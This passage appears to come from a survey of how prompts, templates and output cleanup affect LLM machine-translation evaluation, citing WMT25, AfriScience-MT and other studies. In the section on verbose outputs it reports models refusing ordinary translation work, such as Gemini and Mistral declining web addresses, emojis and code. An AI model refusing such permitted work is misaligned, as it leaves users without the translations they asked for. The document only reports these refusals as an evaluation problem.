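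Mistral's improvement is stranger because the family prompt looks like the harder task. Arcan does not explain it. My best guess from the numbers is that the difference comes from extra text, since a free reply can include more than the translation and a JSON field holds only that.

The French scores fit this explanation. With the family prompt, Mistral's BLEU rose from 26.8 to 37.2, but chrF++ rose only from 58.0 to 60.3. Extra words reduce precision but not recall, so they lower BLEU more than chrF++. Adding five examples to the single-language prompt had almost the same effect on BLEU as the JSON format.

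### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Instruction-tuned models have trained on requests in many different wordings, so paraphrasing a prompt is unlikely to make their answers much worse. But a scoring program that accepts only one exact form will mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

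One study used GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts into 12 templates for each of six benchmarks and tested seven models. It compared rule-based scoring with an LLM judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply matched the answer.

They used two measures of sensitivity. The simpler one is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the templates, which is near zero if the wording makes no difference. The other compares rankings. For two templates i and j and K models, Spearman's rank correlation is

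ρᵢⱼ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

where dₖ is the difference between model k's rank under one template and its rank under the other. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Hua and colleagues averaged this over all pairs of templates.

Arcan's Romance results can illustrate this if we treat the two kinds of prompt as the templates. Llama falls two places while Qwen and Mistral each rise one, so the squared rank differences add up to 6. With three models, ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the negative value shows how badly the two rankings disagree.

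On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt wordings under rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so the rankings still depended a good deal on the template. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. The rules for MATH recognise different ways of writing the same expression, which suggests that careful rules can work as well as a judge.

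Human annotators also marked the answers from all 12 templates for 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, it did so for nearly half of the questions.

None of the six benchmarks involves translation. Three are multiple-choice, and answers on the others are also marked either right or wrong, so a formatting problem can reduce a correct answer's score to zero. Translation metrics give partial credit, so a good translation with an extra sentence attached loses only some of its points.

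In translation, the objection still explains the extra text that Schmidtová and colleagues found, and probably Mistral's low scores with single-language prompts. It doesn't explain replies in the wrong language or Llama's missing translations, which any sensible scoring method should penalise. LLM judges also need prompts, and when Schmidtová and colleagues put spelling mistakes into two judging prompts, the judge's ranking of translation systems tended to agree slightly less with the human one.

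### When the translation itself changes

The best test of the objection is to have people read the translations. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, did this for four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País*, which GPT-5.2 translated into Chinese. They compared four prompts:

- a plain request
- a request with a few sentences of context about the editorial
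- a request that gave the model the role of an expert news translator
- a full brief, with the role, the context, the intended readers and the purpose

Researchers wrote each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations. Two professional translators marked the errors and settled their disagreements in meetings. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

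| Prompt | BLEU | Human score | Major style errors per editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 48.8 | 7.84 | 2.0 |
| With context | 48.4 | 8.30 | 1.3 |
| With role | 48.3 | 8.35 | 0.9 |
| Full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 0.5 |

The annotators ranked the full brief first and the plain request last, while BLEU ranked them the other way round. Lai and Li think this happened because BLEU compared each output with a single reference. A translation in a more suitable style can share fewer words with that reference. In this case, BLEU made a real improvement look like a small loss.

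The improvement was almost entirely in style. Over 12 translations per prompt, awkward phrasings fell from 38 with the plain request to 19 with the full brief, but unidiomatic ones stayed at about 40. The plain request produced no mistranslations, and each of the other prompts produced three.

This is a small study of one model and one kind of text. The significance tests treat the 12 translations per prompt as separate cases, although they come from only four editorials, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. Lai and Li kept no usable record of each annotator's scores, so nobody can check how often the annotators agreed before the meetings. Earlier experiments with ChatGPT, which the researcher He published in 2024, had the opposite result for briefs. Basic prompts did better than prompts with a translation brief, and assigning the role of translator worked best.

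The language of the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's scores. The average human score was 8.33 for English and Spanish prompts and 8.20 for Chinese ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 handles all three languages well, so this result may not hold for a smaller model, or for a prompt in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

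## One template for models trained differently

Sending every model the same prompt removes differences in wording, which can change scores a lot, but the prompt may still be more familiar to some models than to others. It can closely match the examples in one model's training and resemble nothing in another's. The second model may score lower for that reason alone, even if it translates just as well.

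### What different models need from a prompt

A language model tends to do best when the prompt looks like the text that came before good answers in its training.

A base model needs a prompt that the translation would obviously continue, such as one that ends with the label "German:". Without the label, the instruction "Translate this sentence into German" and the sentence after it could come from a language worksheet, where the next line is often another exercise.

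An instruction-tuned model was trained on requests inside its chat template. Without the template's markers, it may continue the user's text instead of answering. Another model family's markers don't help, because they had no special role in this model's training. Online services usually add the right markers automatically, but people who run open models on their own computers often have to do it themselves. Mistakes with markers therefore mostly affect the scores of open models.

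Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used two formats for this reason in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They tested whether three related models with 7 billion parameters use the pronouns in an English sentence to choose between masculine and feminine job titles in Italian. Llama 2 and TowerBase, which adds further pretraining to Llama 2, are base models. TowerInstruct is TowerBase fine-tuned on translation requests. All three models received the same text, which consisted of an instruction to translate from English into Italian, the sentence with the label "English:", and the label "Italian:". The base models' prompt ended there. For TowerInstruct, they put the text inside a user's turn and opened a new turn for the reply, as in the model's training.

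TowerInstruct chose the right gender in 52.0% of the feminine cases, compared with 22.6% for TowerBase. Manna and colleagues credit the fine-tuning, which is probably right, but the prompt format changed along with the model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Using the same format for both models would not have solved the problem, because it would have been wrong for at least one of them.

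If a translation-specialised model was fine-tuned almost entirely on one prompt wording, a different wording can be unfamiliar to it even inside the correct chat template. How much this matters depends on how varied its training prompts were.

With reasoning models, the evaluator also has to decide whether the model should write out its reasoning before it answers, and how long that reasoning may be. These choices often can't be set in the prompt, because many services control reasoning through a separate setting.

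Some comparisons include nearly all of these types. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam et al., 2025) used one short prompt for 15 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 90 billion. Two had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. For translation between distantly related languages, models with up to 7 billion parameters averaged 6.2 BLEU, and those with more than 30 billion averaged 25.1. Larger models very likely translate better, but they may also cope better with an unfamiliar prompt, and a test with only one prompt can't show how much of the gap comes from that.

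### How WMT25 ran 20 models with one script

To compare popular language models systematically, the WMT25 organisers wrote one script to collect translations from 20 of them. It used a zero-shot prompt with a translation brief, submitted whole documents first, and set the temperature to zero. Kocmi and colleagues warn that this "may disadvantage systems tuned for specific MT instructions". They name Tower and the EuroLLM family of open models for European languages, and mark these models with [M] in the results.

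Readers can tell from the mark that the scores may be too low, but not by how much. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), published before the human evaluation, gives automatic scores that offer some clues. These scores combine several metrics on a scale that runs from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst. An asterisk stands for the organisers' mark.

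| Model | English to Czech | English to Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ 9B* | 11.4 | 31.9 |
| Tower+ 72B* | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B* | 18.9 | 14.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B* | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 16.0 | 9.7 |

Tower+ 9B did better than Gemma 3 12B, a larger general-purpose model, on Czech and far worse on Egyptian Arabic. The prompt was much the same for both languages, so it can't explain most of the difference between the Czech and Arabic results. A better explanation is that Tower+ supports Czech but not Egyptian Arabic. EuroLLM 9B supports both languages and trailed Aya Expanse 8B on both. The prompt could be the reason, or EuroLLM could be the weaker model.

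Rerunning Tower+ and EuroLLM on the same texts with the prompts from their training would show how large the disadvantage was. Without that run, readers can't tell whether Tower+ 9B would have stayed at 11.4 for Czech or moved up several places.

The same ranking also includes entries from 36 outside teams, who did not have to use the script. They received the instructions with the test texts but could prompt their models however they liked. The ranking therefore mixes models that their developers set up with models that the organisers ran in a standard way.

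Two entries show what a team could gain from this freedom. IRB-MT used Gemma 3 12B without further training, but with its own prompts and reasoning steps. It scored 12.6 for Czech and 10.8 for Egyptian Arabic, slightly better than the 13.4 and 11.7 that the organisers' script got from the same model. The reasoning steps may account for some of that gain. Gemma is also a general model, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the script disadvantaged Tower+ or EuroLLM.

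Reasoning settings also differed. The organisers turned reasoning off for Qwen3-235B "to prevent collection errors" and left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no length limit. According to the preliminary ranking, this multiplied Gemini's output by 6.6. Gemini produced 16.4 million tokens in total at a cost of $251, compared with 3.4 million tokens and $2.50 for Qwen.

Human annotators later ranked Gemini first overall, but the data can't show how much reasoning contributed to that. The result is still useful for choosing between the two models as the organisers ran them, but it doesn't establish that Gemini translates better when both models reason or when neither does.

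The shared temperature probably matters less. When Abdulmumin and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.6 for four commercial models, the average COMET score changed by at most 0.7 points.

### When a specialised model gets the wrong prompt

Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026), in *AfriScience-MT*, tested translation between English and six African languages, in both directions, on plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Their seven open models included TranslateGemma 12B, Google's translation-specialised model. They tried a plain prompt with no examples and with five, and a more elaborate prompt, template 5, with ten. The templated runs were therefore not zero-shot. These are the average chrF scores:

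| Model | Plain prompt, no examples | Plain prompt, five examples | Template 5, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 12B | 32.9 | 36.1 | 12.2 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 30.9 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 30.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.2 | 30.6 | 34.9 |
| AfriqueLlama 8B | 25.0 | 29.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 24.6 | 27.7 |
| AfriqueQwen 8B | 11.3 | 17.9 | 12.0 |

With the plain prompt, adding five examples raised every score but didn't change the ranking, and TranslateGemma stayed first. With template 5 and ten examples, TranslateGemma fell to fifth and Gemma 2 rose from fourth to first.

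The paper reports no result for TranslateGemma using template 5 with fewer examples, so the drop could come from the template, the larger number of examples or the combination. For the six other models tested with both five and ten examples in template 5, the additional five raised chrF by at most 2.4 points. The larger number of examples is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, although none of the six models specialises in translation.

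Abdulmumin and colleagues blame a mismatch with TranslateGemma's training format. Their tests on whole documents, which used the plain prompt, support this. TranslateGemma had the highest chrF of the open models in those tests, 38.2 with no examples and 38.4 with one. So it could translate this material, and adding an example to a simple prompt did not lower its score.

With template 5, TranslateGemma averaged 17.6 chrF out of English but only 6.8 into English, which is usually the easier direction. From Amharic into English, it scored 0.5. Almost any English text would score higher because it would share more character sequences with the English reference. Most of the output was therefore probably in the Amharic script rather than English.

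SSA-COMET, a version of COMET for African languages, is designed to measure meaning, but it did not detect this. TranslateGemma's score rose from 37.7 with the plain zero-shot prompt to 45.7 with template 5. The researchers attribute such increases to fluent text in the wrong language. TranslateGemma still dropped from third to sixth among the open models on this metric because most of the others gained more.

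Narrow training on translation can't fully explain the drop, because AfriqueLlama, which had further pretraining on African languages, lost almost as many points as TranslateGemma between the plain prompt with five examples and template 5.

The researchers chose template 5 after comparing five templates on six models, four of them commercial. For each model, template 5 was the best or within half a COMET point of the best. They then used it for all 11 models in the study. The three models whose output broke down were not among the six, which helps explain why the researchers had no warning.

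The results for the six models also showed little sign that templates could change a ranking. Five of the models kept the same chrF order in all nine combinations of template and number of examples that the researchers tried. The sixth, GPT-5.4, is left out of this comparison because the paper gives two conflicting chrF scores for it with template 5 and ten examples. An evaluator could reasonably conclude from these results that the template hardly matters, and then get a badly misleading score for TranslateGemma.

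### When a template changes the ranking

A simple statistical model separates template effects that change a ranking from those that don't. Write the score of model m with template t as

y(m,t) = mean + model(m) + template(t) + interaction(m,t)

The mean is the average score over all models and templates. The model term is how far a model's average lies above or below that mean, and the template term is the same for a template. The interaction is the remainder. It is positive when a model scores higher with a template than the other terms predict, and negative when it scores lower.

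To compare models a and b with the same template, subtract one score from the other:

y(a,t) − y(b,t) = model(a) − model(b) + interaction(a,t) − interaction(b,t)

When one model's score is subtracted from another's on the same template, the mean and the template term cancel, so a template that lowers every model's score by five points changes no ranking. The gap between two models varies across templates only if model and template interact, and the models' order changes only if the interaction's effect is larger than the gap between their average scores.

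An invented example shows how much can depend on this:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 84 | 83 | 83.5 | 84 |
| Small | 80 | 79 | 79.5 | 80 |
| Specialised | 78 | 85 | 81.5 | 85 |

The overall mean is 81.5, which is also the specialised model's average, so its model term is zero. Template 1 averages 80.7 over the three models, so its template term is −0.8. Adding both terms to the overall mean gives an expected score of 80.7 for the specialised model with template 1, but it scored 78. The interaction is therefore −2.7 with template 1 and +2.7 with template 2.

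The ranking now depends on how the evaluator treats the templates:

- With template 1 alone, the order is general, small, specialised.
- With the average of both, it is general, specialised, small.
- With each model's best template, it is specialised, general, small.

The same underlying scores place the specialised model last, second or first. The template averages are also misleading, because template 2 averages 1.7 points higher than template 1 but is worse for two of the three models.

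In the zero-shot results from AfriScience-MT, the prompt template changed which of two Gemini models ranked higher. For translation out of English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 38.2 chrF with the plain prompt, behind the older Gemini 1.5 Flash at 39.9. Averaged over three other zero-shot templates, the newer model scored 46.0 and the older one 40.6. The ranking also reversed when measured with COMET.

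Changing the prompt raised the newer model's chrF by 7.8 points and the older one's by 0.7. The newer model gained 7.1 points more, enough to overcome its initial deficit of 1.7. So a prompt change can reverse the ranking of general models as well as specialised ones, even two generations of one company's model. Abdulmumin and colleagues report the plain and templated results separately and do not compare them, so something besides the wording may also have differed between the runs.

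Each combination of model and template has only one score, so the interaction term also includes random error. A reversal of half a point may be chance, but TranslateGemma's fall of more than 20 points is too large to be.

### Four ways to choose

Evaluators have four main policies for dealing with templates, and each one answers a different question.

| Policy | Question | Runs needed for each model |
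|---|---|---|
| One shared template | How well does the model handle this particular request? | The test once |
| Each developer's recommended template | How well does it translate when people use it as intended? | The test once |
| The best of several templates | How well can a careful user get it to translate? | Development data once per template, then the test once |
| The average over several templates | How well does it translate for someone whose wording is hard to predict? | The test once per template |

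A shared template favours general models trained on many kinds of request. It also favours models similar to those the evaluator tried it on, as happened with template 5. Using one template for every model takes the least work, is the easiest policy to repeat, and prevents evaluators from tuning the prompt to help a particular model.

There is a good argument for testing chatbots with a shared template, since many users never read the documentation and coping with an ordinary request is part of being a good translation tool. The argument is weaker for a model like TranslateGemma, which developers are likely to build into software with the right prompt already in place. Testing such a model with the wrong format mostly measures a mistake that an informed user wouldn't make.

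A shared prompt is easier to justify when it contains part of the task, like the instructions that WMT planned to attach to each text in 2026. If a model's usual format has no place for a glossary or a request for formal language, using that format could leave out something the user needs. WMT (2026) also introduced an option for researchers who contribute smaller test suites to specify the prompt, which gives the choice to the people who know what their test is supposed to measure.

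Testing each model with its developer's recommended template favours specialised models and companies that write good documentation. Using it takes only one run per model, but the evaluator has to find each format, implement it and check that it works. Many general models have no recommended translation prompt, so the evaluator still has to invent one. A developer could also have picked its template by trying dozens on a public test set.

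Supporters of testing each model with its recommended template argue that customers will use that template too, so any benefit from it is real. That is convincing as long as the templates contain the same information. If one names the target region and intended readers while another names only the language, the evaluator is comparing responses to two different requests. A reasonable rule would be to let the format vary but give every model the same facts about the job.

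Choosing the best of several templates for each model gives every model the same opportunity for tuning. But it favours models whose scores vary a lot between templates, because a model with one excellent template and four terrible ones is scored only on the excellent one. It also favours models whose training format is on the list. One can defend the method because serious users try several prompts and keep the one that works.

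Evaluators have to choose the template on development data, meaning texts outside the final test. Suppose five templates are equally good for a model and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.6 points too high on average. An evaluator who chooses the template by its test score and reports that same score therefore overstates the model's quality. Scoring the chosen template on new texts removes this bias.

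Development data usually needs reference translations, which are scarce for low-resource languages. The final prompt is still zero-shot, but it was chosen with the help of translated text.

Choosing the best template for each model sometimes changes the results little. Abdulmumin and colleagues compared four commercial models, giving each its best template with ten examples. Switching GPT-4o from template 5 to template 3 raised its COMET score for translation out of English from 63.5 to 64.1, still below Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of about 65.

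Averaging over several templates favours models that do fairly well with any wording. It needs no development data, and it makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky prompt. Running several templates also shows how much each model's score varies. The usual objection is that nobody translates with an average template. Defenders can answer that when a user's wording is unpredictable, the average is the best forecast of how well the model will translate.

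That answer depends on whether the list of templates resembles what people write. In the invented example, let w be the share of templates that behave like template 2. The averages are then 84 − w for the general model, 80 − w for the small one and 78 + 7w for the specialised one. The specialised model comes last if w is below a quarter, second if w is between a quarter and three quarters, and first if w is above three quarters. Adding three more paraphrases of template 1 to the original pair lowers w from a half to a fifth, which moves the specialised model from second place to last even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about it.

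Averaging over templates is much less practical with human evaluation. At WMT25, the 14 models with published costs took about $411 to run, so five templates would have cost roughly $2,100, and annotators would have had five times as many translations to judge. If an automatic metric is used to choose the best template first, people judge only one output per model. But the template that scores best on the metric may not be the one people would rate highest.

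When a comparison mixes general and specialised models, the most useful compromise is probably to run every model with a shared template, then rerun the specialised models with their recommended templates. If the ranking stays the same, readers don't need to worry about the choice of template. If it changes, the evaluator should publish both rankings, since someone pasting text into a chat window and someone building translation software may need different models.

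At WMT25, running an open model with 7 to 32 billion parameters cost between $0.70 and $5.70, so a second automatic score for Tower+ and EuroLLM would have been cheap, even for the larger versions.

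## Getting the translation out of the reply

With any prompt, a model's reply can contain something other than a single translation in the requested language. The scoring program treats all the text it receives as the translation, so the evaluator must decide beforehand what to remove and what to count as a failure. These decisions can change a score by more than the difference between two good models' scores.

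### What comes back

Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, collected examples from WMT's 2024 round, including those below that name a model. Besides a clean translation, a reply may contain:

- **A preamble**, such as "Certainly! Here is the Czech version:".
- **Notes.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated a price of $699 into German, then added that it had changed the dollar sign to a euro sign and offered a version with the dollar sign.
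- **Several alternatives.** For "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro gave both "mehr Miniaturkram" and "mehr Miniatursachen", and explained that the first is more colloquial.
- **A copy of the source or the prompt**, for instance the English sentence again, with the German below it.
- **A refusal.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to translate a line of dialogue because it might be under copyright, and offered a summary instead.
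- **An answer to the source text.** A model that receives "How do I reset my password?" for translation into Polish may write instructions, in Polish, for resetting one.
- **Off-target output**, such as Russian in reply to a request for Ukrainian.
- **Damaged paragraphs.** Five paragraphs go in and four come out, because the model merged two of them or stopped early.

A program can still recover the translation from a reply that also contains a preamble, notes or a copy of the source text. If the reply offers alternative translations, the program also has to pick one. There is nothing to recover if the model refuses, answers the source text instead of translating it, or replies in the wrong language.

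Some notes are hard to cut out. Cohere's Command R+ put one in the middle of a Chinese sentence, explaining in brackets that Cerberus is the dog that guards the underworld in Greek myth. Human translators sometimes do the same, so the note isn't obviously an error.

### Refusals and notes in 2024

Briakou's team studied translations from English into eight languages by eight general models. The prompts included three example translations, so this was not a zero-shot test. Without the examples, the replies might have contained more extra text. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label refusals, alternatives and comments. In a manual check, Gemini was right about roughly 90% of the replies it flagged.

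For 5% to 13% of the source segments, depending on the language, at least one of the eight models refused to translate or added extra text. Refusals were the most common problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the most of these replies in total, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4 and Cohere's Aya 23 produced almost none. Aya 23 did return some empty replies, which are unexplained refusals.

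The models refused for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to offensive or copyrighted text, whereas Gemini and Mistral Large mostly refused web addresses, emojis and code. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for only 3%. Comments depended more on text length, and short texts with little context led to most of them. Of the replies with comments, 83% offered more than one translation.

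To measure the effect on rankings, Briakou and colleagues scored the models with MetricX, a neural metric on which lower is better. They then removed every segment that had drawn a refusal or extra text from any model, and scored the rest. These are the results for Czech:

| Model | All segments | Remaining segments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4 | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.73 | 1.71 |

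Gemini went from last of these three to first. It was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and for six after. Human scores changed too, with Gemini's average MQM penalty in German falling from 2.20 to 1.36 while GPT-4's stayed at about 1.6. The annotators had no suitable category for such replies and marked them as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

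Briakou and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation is unfair to models that write more than the translation. This is persuasive for replies that offer alternatives, since a user with two good options loses very little, but much less so for refusals, which leave the user with no translation. Removing the segments also removed many short texts and social media posts, on which Gemini may have been weaker anyway. The experiment shows that the ranking depended on these replies, but not that the second ranking is fairer.

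### A standard prompt that invited explanations

Those eight models are now old. Qian and Scherrer (2026) report more recent rates in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* They tested 15 systems on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 texts per pair. They began with the labels-only prompt, but some models added so much explanation that automatic scores became unreliable.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, translated two sentences about oil prices into Czech, then added a list headed "Explanation of choices" that was more than twice as long as the translation. The list included a note that "dollars" is "dolarů" in Czech.

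The researchers wrote two replacements. The first was "Translate the following English into Czech:", and the second added "and only output the target text". They then counted the clean replies, in which a program found neither explanatory text nor the wrong language. The table gives the percentage of clean replies for some of the models.

| Model | Labels only | Plain request | "Only output the target text" |
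|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7 | 0.3 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 39.3 | not tested | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.4 | 72.0 | 90.9 |
| T5Gemma XL | 53.7 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 30.5 | 92.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 83.4 | 68.3 | 96.4 |
| Tower+ 72B | 94.9 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

A clearer request made Gemma, Llama and Aya add more text than the bare labels did. Adding "and only output the target text" removed most of the extra text and didn't hurt the translation-specialised Tower+, which had hardly needed the instruction. With the original prompt, an evaluator would have scored Gemma mostly on its explanations, although it translates about as well as the best general models in the study.

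The study doesn't include the strongest commercial models of 2026, so these rates may not apply to them.

### Detecting explanations and wrong languages

Qian and Scherrer searched the replies for explanations using a list of words such as "explanation", "indicate" and "analysis". Even with the strict prompt, the search flagged about 3% of the replies from most models. Many of these are probably false alarms, because ordinary texts contain such words too, and six of the 22 language pairs have English as the target. Qwen3 30B's rate stayed between 2.6% and 3.0% whichever prompt it received, as one would expect if the words came from the source texts. Running the same search on the human references would show how many of the hits are false.

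To detect off-target output, they used a language identifier from fastText, an open-source library. They counted a reply as off-target if the identifier guessed, with more than 60% confidence, that it was in a language other than the target.

The language identifier can label a good translation as English if it comes with long English notes. With the labels-only prompt, it flagged 31.8% of Gemma's replies as being in the wrong language. The shares of replies with explanations (97.32%) and clean replies (2.68%) add up to 100%, so every flagged reply also had an explanation. The plain request gave the same 31.8%, or 7/22, which is consistent with the identifier flagging every reply in seven of the 22 language pairs. With the strict prompt, the rate fell to 0.5%, so Gemma had most likely been writing in the right language under the other two prompts as well.

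T5Gemma's problem was real. Even with the strict prompt, 13.2% of its replies were in the wrong language and had no detectable explanation.

The evaluator should extract the translation before identifying its language. Replies made up of names and numbers are still hard to identify, and closely related languages such as Danish and Norwegian are easy to confuse. Lowering the confidence required to flag a reply as off-target catches more of these replies, but also flags more that are in the right language. When the two languages use different scripts, counting the letters from each script is more reliable. Some check is necessary because COMET can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language.

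### What the cleaned-up replies showed

With the strict prompt in place, Qian and Scherrer could return to their main question, which was why models translate some pairs badly. They proposed a measure called the token activation rate, the share of a model's vocabulary that appears when its tokeniser splits up a sample of text in a given language:

rate = distinct tokens used ÷ tokens in the vocabulary

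Their Arabic sample used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, a rate of 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low rates in nearly every model. For each language pair, the researchers added the two languages' rates and correlated the sum with COMET. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except DeepSeek's non-reasoning version, where it was 0.32. The rate is a stand-in for the amount of training text in a language. For the two models whose developers publish that amount, ranking languages by the rate and by the published amount gave fairly similar results. The correlation doesn't establish that the vocabulary itself causes bad translations.

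Reasoning models also tended to write longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate, though the correlation was weak. Longer reasoning went with better translations in some models but not in others.

The study's finding that models do worse on pairs without English is also doubtful. Six of the ten pairs without English came from translated TED talks. For Gemma 3 27B, those six averaged 0.728 on COMET and the other four 0.860, close to its average of 0.868 for pairs with English. Most TED talks are in English, so a Korean–French pair probably consists of two translations of an English original, which may not match each other closely. That could lower the scores even when the model translates well. Qian and Scherrer suggest that Chinese–French scores poorly because the languages are so different, but Chinese–French is also one of the TED pairs.

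Some replies apparently contained extra text despite the strict prompt. From English into Russian, Qwen2.5 32B scored 4.1 BLEU, while a reasoning model built on the same base scored 20.6. Their COMET scores were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.86. A few replies thousands of words long could explain why the models differ so much more on BLEU, which pools its counts across all texts, so that such replies can outweigh the rest. COMET scores each text separately, so an overlong reply lowers only its own score.

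### How much extra text costs

Suppose a model produces a perfect translation of 100 characters and puts a 60-character preamble before it. If no sequence in the preamble happens to match the reference, precision is 100/160 = 0.625. Recall is still 1, because the whole reference is there. With the formula for chrF,

chrF = 5 × 0.625 × 1 / (4 × 0.625 + 1) = 0.893

so the score falls from 100 to about 89. BLEU has no recall term, and its penalty applies only to output that is too short. It falls to about 62.

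More generally, if the extra text is k times as long as the perfect translation, chrF is 5/(5 + k) and BLEU is 1/(1 + k), before multiplying by 100:

| Length of extra text | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times the translation | 89.3 | 62.5 |
| As long as the translation | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| 2.5 times the translation | 66.7 | 28.6 |

The last row is roughly what Gemma's reply about oil prices would have been if its Czech had been perfect. Ordinary translations lose fewer points because they start with lower scores. The 60-character preamble would lower a chrF score of 60 to about 54 and a BLEU score of 30 to about 19, more than enough to reorder a close ranking.

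Removing too much text lowers the score even more. Suppose a program keeps only the text before the first line break, and the model has correctly translated five paragraphs of equal length. Precision is 1 but recall is 0.2, so chrF drops to 24. The BLEU score drops to about 2 because BLEU penalizes short output.

### Whole documents

Models can also lose the paragraph breaks in long texts. When that happened, the WMT25 script switched to sending one paragraph at a time. Of the 14 models for which Kocmi and colleagues report rates, GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the material as whole documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%. The other 12 translated 71% or less, including Claude 4 at 67.5% and DeepSeek V3 at 57.2%. The five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 27.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 49.3%. The organisers attribute the failures to the limited length of text that some models can handle and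 to lost paragraph breaks.

Translating a paragraph on its own is a different task from translating it as part of the whole text. If one paragraph ends with a lamp and the next begins "It was broken", a translator working into German needs to know about the lamp, because "Lampe" is feminine and "it" has to become "sie". Names, technical terms and the choice between formal and informal "you" can also vary from one paragraph to the next. But a single paragraph is short and has no paragraph breaks to lose, so a weak model may translate it more completely.

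How much context the fallback removes depends on the kind of text. The English fiction was two chapters of about 5,000 words each, and a model that translated them paragraph by paragraph lost nearly all of the story around each sentence. Each English speech transcript was a single segment, so there was little or no context to lose.

The fallback let the organisers score nearly everything, but you can't tell from the scores which models failed at first. Outside teams had to deal with such failures themselves, because the organisers required their entries to pass a script that checked for missing translations and lost paragraph breaks.

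Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, compares its own model with others in *zero shot document level mt bench*. It avoids some of these failures by sending at most 20 paragraphs at a time. Tilde reports that even the best models can't reliably return the right number of paragraphs, and that they merge or drop more as the text gets longer. In its sample prompt, Tilde numbers each paragraph and asks the model to use the same numbers in the translation.

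The numbers also limit the damage from an error. Suppose a model merges the third and fourth of 20 paragraphs. A program that matches paragraphs by position would then compare the translation of the fifth with the reference for the fourth, and so on to the end, leaving 17 of the 20 references without the right translation. With numbers, only the third and fourth paragraphs are affected.

### Ways to get a clean translation

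The easiest remedy is a stricter instruction. It worked for nearly every model that Qian and Scherrer tested, and Briakou and colleagues found that asking for the translation "and nothing else" works quite well. It doesn't help with most refusals or with languages the model handles poorly.

Delimiters are marks that show where the translation begins and ends. Tilde's prompt specifies three backticks on either side, so a program can ignore any preamble outside them. If the model omits the closing marks, the program needs a rule for handling the reply.

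JSON is stricter, and a program usually rejects the whole reply if it contains even a small formatting mistake. In Arcan's test with four Germanic languages, Llama 3.2 3B's 665 incomplete replies lacked 2,660 translations, exactly four per reply, so none of them yielded even one translation. If the model had just forgotten a language now and then, some replies would have yielded two or three. The pattern looks more like invalid JSON, so some of the "missing" translations may have been in replies that the program couldn't read.

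Stripping rules can delete known opening phrases, anything after "Note:", or a copy of the source text. They are fast and give the same result every time, but they miss unfamiliar wordings and can delete part of a real translation, such as a note that was in the source text. If an evaluator writes the rules after reading one model's replies, they will also work better on that model's replies than on others. The rules can be tested on the human reference translations, which a good rule should leave unchanged.

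A second language model can extract the translation even when the reply is worded in a way that no rule anticipates. But it may also correct the translation or pick the best of several alternatives, and the score then partly reflects the extractor's ability. To guard against this, evaluators can accept its output only if that exact text appears in the original reply, and can tell it to take the first alternative.

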